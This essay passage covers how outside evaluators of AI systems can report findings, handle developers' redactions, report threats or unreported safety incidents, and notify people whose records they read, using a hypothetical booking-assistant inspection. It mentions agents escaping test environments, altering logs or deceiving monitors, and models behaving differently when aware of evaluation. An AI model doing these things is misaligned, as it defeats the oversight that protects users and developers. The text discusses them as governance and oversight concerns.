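Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reserves the power to check and approve what newcomers write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. According to the company, it normally cuts only confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are substantial. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details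 without consent, so some developers may have accepted much looser terms.

In its reply, Anthropic concedes that there is a veto over newcomers, who have the least reputation to protect them in a dispute. Money can add to the pressure. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

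OpenAI's terms have loosened over the past year. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and classed the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. A tester who found an unreleased model lying needed OpenAI's permission to report it publicly.

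Under the pilot agreed in November 2026, Transluce has editorial control of its report and accepts no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if those restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings.

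The same agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because Transluce could report its findings about such a model only to the board committee, whereas outsiders know how the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack behaved because the investigators could publish.

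In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing a misunderstood remark, but if an employee describes a problem and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

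The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published in September, calls for more freedom for evaluators. Under its terms, companies could redact only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could speak to a company's board without going through management, and could say publicly where they disagreed with each other or with the company's staff. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups, which would benefit from these terms.

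The letter also asks for the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This exception would have to be flexible, because an investigator sometimes needs to read a customer's records to explain what an agent did to that customer.

### When a trade secret is also evidence

Developers have a reasonable case for some control over what evaluators publish. Competitors will read any public report, and a secret cannot be recovered after publication. An evaluator may not realise that a passing detail about training would save a rival months of work. Worries about leaks have also led companies to discuss observers and limits on evaluators working for rivals.

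Evaluators face a difficulty because a company's most valuable secrets often bear on the danger its models pose. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, rivals would like to know how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, but so would anyone worried that AI will soon build more powerful AI without much human involvement. After a November 2026 report found that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR.

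The 0.7 threshold for health guesses in the booking assistant's note creates a smaller conflict of this kind. If the score is an accurate probability, about three in ten of the guesses just above the threshold are wrong. Ruth needs this fact to explain why healthy patients may lose their morning appointments, but the developer could reasonably call the threshold a trade secret. She could write that the assistant acts on guesses with a substantial chance of being wrong, and give the exact number to a regulator. The vaguer statement will not always be enough, particularly if the developer disputes the finding and the number would settle the argument.

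Companies and evaluators could settle such conflicts in several ways:

| Settlement | Who decides what to remove | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The developer | It can suppress a finding or the whole report | OpenAI's published 2025 contract terms |
| Review period | The evaluator, after hearing the developer's objections | An evaluator who wants to return may give way | METR's one-week notice of its draft |
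| Neutral referee | An outsider whom both sides accept | Disputes take time, and another person learns the secrets | The mediators that Brundage and colleagues propose |
| Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | The developer, but the regulator can see what it removed | The public has to rely on the regulator to act | Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act |

METR's arrangement was a mixture, because the companies could not veto the report but could withhold their own non-public facts from it.

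A review period is most useful for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The period needs a firm end. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the supplier 90 days and then publishes even if the supplier has not fixed the flaw. Ruth's finding about morning appointments would not help an attacker, so two weeks to check her facts would be plenty.

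The best arrangement would combine a short review period with a fixed list of permitted reasons for redaction. A referee would rule only on disputed passages, and the evaluator could publish after a set deadline. The regulator would receive the developer's secrets in full, but seldom the names of users and bystanders, because it can judge whether the assistant is unfair without knowing that one of the patients is Luis Reyes. Transluce's use of a board committee is a weaker substitute for the regulator, because the committee can put pressure on OpenAI's executives but cannot enforce the law.

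### Planned crimes and people in danger

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. It contacted the police after the shooting.

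Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. OpenAI has argued that reporting people too readily can also cause harm, for instance when police arrive at the home of a distressed teenager. But it changed its reporting criteria, told the government that it would have reported the account under the new ones, and disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

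Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. The case shows a problem with requiring a threat to be imminent, because someone may describe a plan long before acting on it. But dropping the requirement would produce many more false alarms. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 accounts that software has flagged for violent language, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise eight of the ten and wrongly judge 1% of the others to be dangerous, they will send the police about 1,008 names, including those of eight future attackers.

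OpenAI's reviewers were looking for such threats, whereas an inspector might come across one while checking appointment times. In most of the United States, a private person has no general duty to report a planned crime, though many states require certain professionals to report child abuse, and some require all adults to do so. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, but Ruth is not a therapist. German law is stricter and makes it a crime not to report certain planned offences, including murder.

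Other laws permit a warning without requiring one. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose a patient's information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The American law on stored messages lets a service provider give police the contents of messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Ruth is not the provider, so her contract matters more. The excerpts OpenAI published allow disclosures required by law or a court order but contain no exception for a voluntary warning. A court might well refuse to punish someone who broke an NDA to save a life, but an inspector should not have to rely on that.

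An inspector may also be unable to give a useful warning. If the developer has replaced names with codes, Ruth might read a threat against "Person 14" without knowing who that is or where they live, and only the company can look it up. The inspection agreement should therefore name someone at the company who can identify the account and be reached at any hour. If that person doesn't respond in time, the agreement should let her take what she knows to the police.

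This permission should cover serious physical harm that somebody can still prevent, but not past offences unless a law requires a report. Without that limit, inspectors could end up like the Geek Squad technicians whom the FBI paid for information. Ruth should also not search for crimes. Where there is time, a second person should read the passage before anyone calls the police, because a user who asks an assistant how poison works may be writing a novel.

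Most dangers an inspector finds will probably be more ordinary. Suppose the booking assistant also sends medication reminders, and a log shows that Luis gets two reminders every evening to take his blood thinner. He may be taking a double dose, which could cause dangerous bleeding. The police can't help with this, so Ruth should tell the booking company. The company should phone Dana the same day and then check whether other patients are getting duplicate reminders.

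### Safety incidents that a company has not reported

An inspector might also find that an agent has escaped its test environment or altered its own logs, and that the developer has told nobody outside the company. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty falls on the developer, but the state must also accept reports from the public, so Ruth could submit one if her contract allowed it. However, many worrying events fall outside the law's narrow definition of a critical incident.

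Reporting of other incidents is mostly voluntary. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a framework for reporting incidents publicly after identifying six new ones. According to Curi, the proposal brings in third-party auditors for more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety group SaferAI, welcomed such steps but told her that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough. A month later, hundreds of scientists called in an open letter for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth.

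Until any of these proposals becomes law, an evaluator has to rely on her contract, which could include a reporting clause modelled on the auditors' Section 10A. The clause has to define which incidents qualify. A good definition would cover events in which an agent acted outside its authorised environment, disabled or deceived a monitor during real work, or harmed someone outside the company. "Any unsafe behaviour" would be too broad, because evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour and almost every test would qualify.

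### Whistleblower laws and outside contractors

Company policies tend to protect employees better than outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation to people who raise concerns in good faith, and refers suppliers to a separate code of conduct. OpenAI also says its employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. A company's promise is useful, but evaluators would prefer a right they can enforce in court.

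American law gives outside inspectors scattered protection:

- **SB 53.** California's AI law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not extend this protection to outside contractors.
- **The Sarbanes-Oxley Act.** In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. It covers reports of fraud and breaches of SEC rules, so it would help an evaluator who reported that Google had deceived investors about safety. It would not help one who reported a dangerous but lawful model.
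- **Trade-secret law.** Since 2016 federal law has protected anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This covers contractors as well as employees, but it does not cover telling a journalist.
- **SEC rules.** Nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law.

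Europe protects outsiders more fully, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026, the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. An inspector with reasonable grounds can report directly to an authority, and the company cannot hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She can go public only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

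None of these laws deals well with the retaliation that a critical evaluator is most likely to face, which is that the developer doesn't invite her back. The directive's examples of retaliation include cancelling a supplier's contract early, but it would be hard to prove that a company declined a new contract out of revenge. The September letter therefore calls for funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will still have money after an unflattering report. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

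Scholars had asked for stronger protection well before embedded evaluations began. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted legal and technical "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. These would stop companies from suing good-faith evaluators or closing their accounts.

Reporting inside the company first may be no safer than going to a regulator. AIWI, which advises AI workers considering raising concerns, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who raise concerns probably start with their employer, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. Still, internal reports can lead to retaliation, so an inspector should get advice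 and keep a lawful record of her report before she sends it.

### Telling people that someone read their records

Dana has a good claim to know that a stranger read her entries. She may want to change a password, correct a mistake or stop using the assistant. Knowing that she will be told also discourages inspectors from opening more than they need. If the company doesn't tell her, she has to trust its access log, which she can't see.

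If software scans 100,000 accounts during an inspection but a person reads entries from only 60, writing to all 100,000 would frighten many people needlessly, and they might ignore a later notice about a real leak. A general notice about automated scans is enough for most of them, but the company should write individually to the 60. A useful letter would give specifics, such as "Between 2 and 9 June, an outside auditor read three entries in your account to check how we offer appointments. She has deleted her copies."

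HIPAA deals with part of this problem in health care by letting patients ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records over the past six years, including those to government oversight agencies. An agency can have the hospital leave an audit off the list for a set time by stating in writing that listing it would probably impede the agency's work. But the list omits disclosures for the hospital's own operations, so a patient would not learn from it about an auditor the hospital had hired.

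Early notice can defeat an inspection. A user who suspects she is under investigation for fraud may delete the evidence, and clinic staff may behave better for a month if they know an auditor is checking the clinic's bookings. The agent may also find out. Dana's assistant can read her email, so if the company emails her during the inspection, the assistant may learn that Ruth is watching it and save that to memory. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Notice should therefore come after the test, or through a channel the agent can't access.

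A delay in notice needs an end date and approval from someone other than the inspector. Federal wiretap law is a possible model. A judge must have notice sent to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end, but can postpone the notice for good cause. The judge also decides whether to notify other people whose conversations the police intercepted. The GDPR similarly lets a controller that obtained data from another source withhold notice if it would seriously impair the purpose of the work. The controller must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing general information about the inspection.

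Telling bystanders is harder, because the booking company might have to collect more information about Luis to find his address. Searching every customer's memory for his name would also expose other people called Luis Reyes. If the company reached him, a letter about "health information in your daughter's account" could reveal both the guess about dementia and what Dana had been saying about him. For most bystanders, the least harmful choice would be a public notice describing the inspection and how to ask questions about it.

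That is not enough if the inspection shows that the assistant harmed the bystander. Luis lost morning appointments because of a guess he never saw, and he may want to complain. The company should tell him that a software fault limited the times he was offered, and that he can ask for the details. He could then decide whether to learn what the assistant had guessed.
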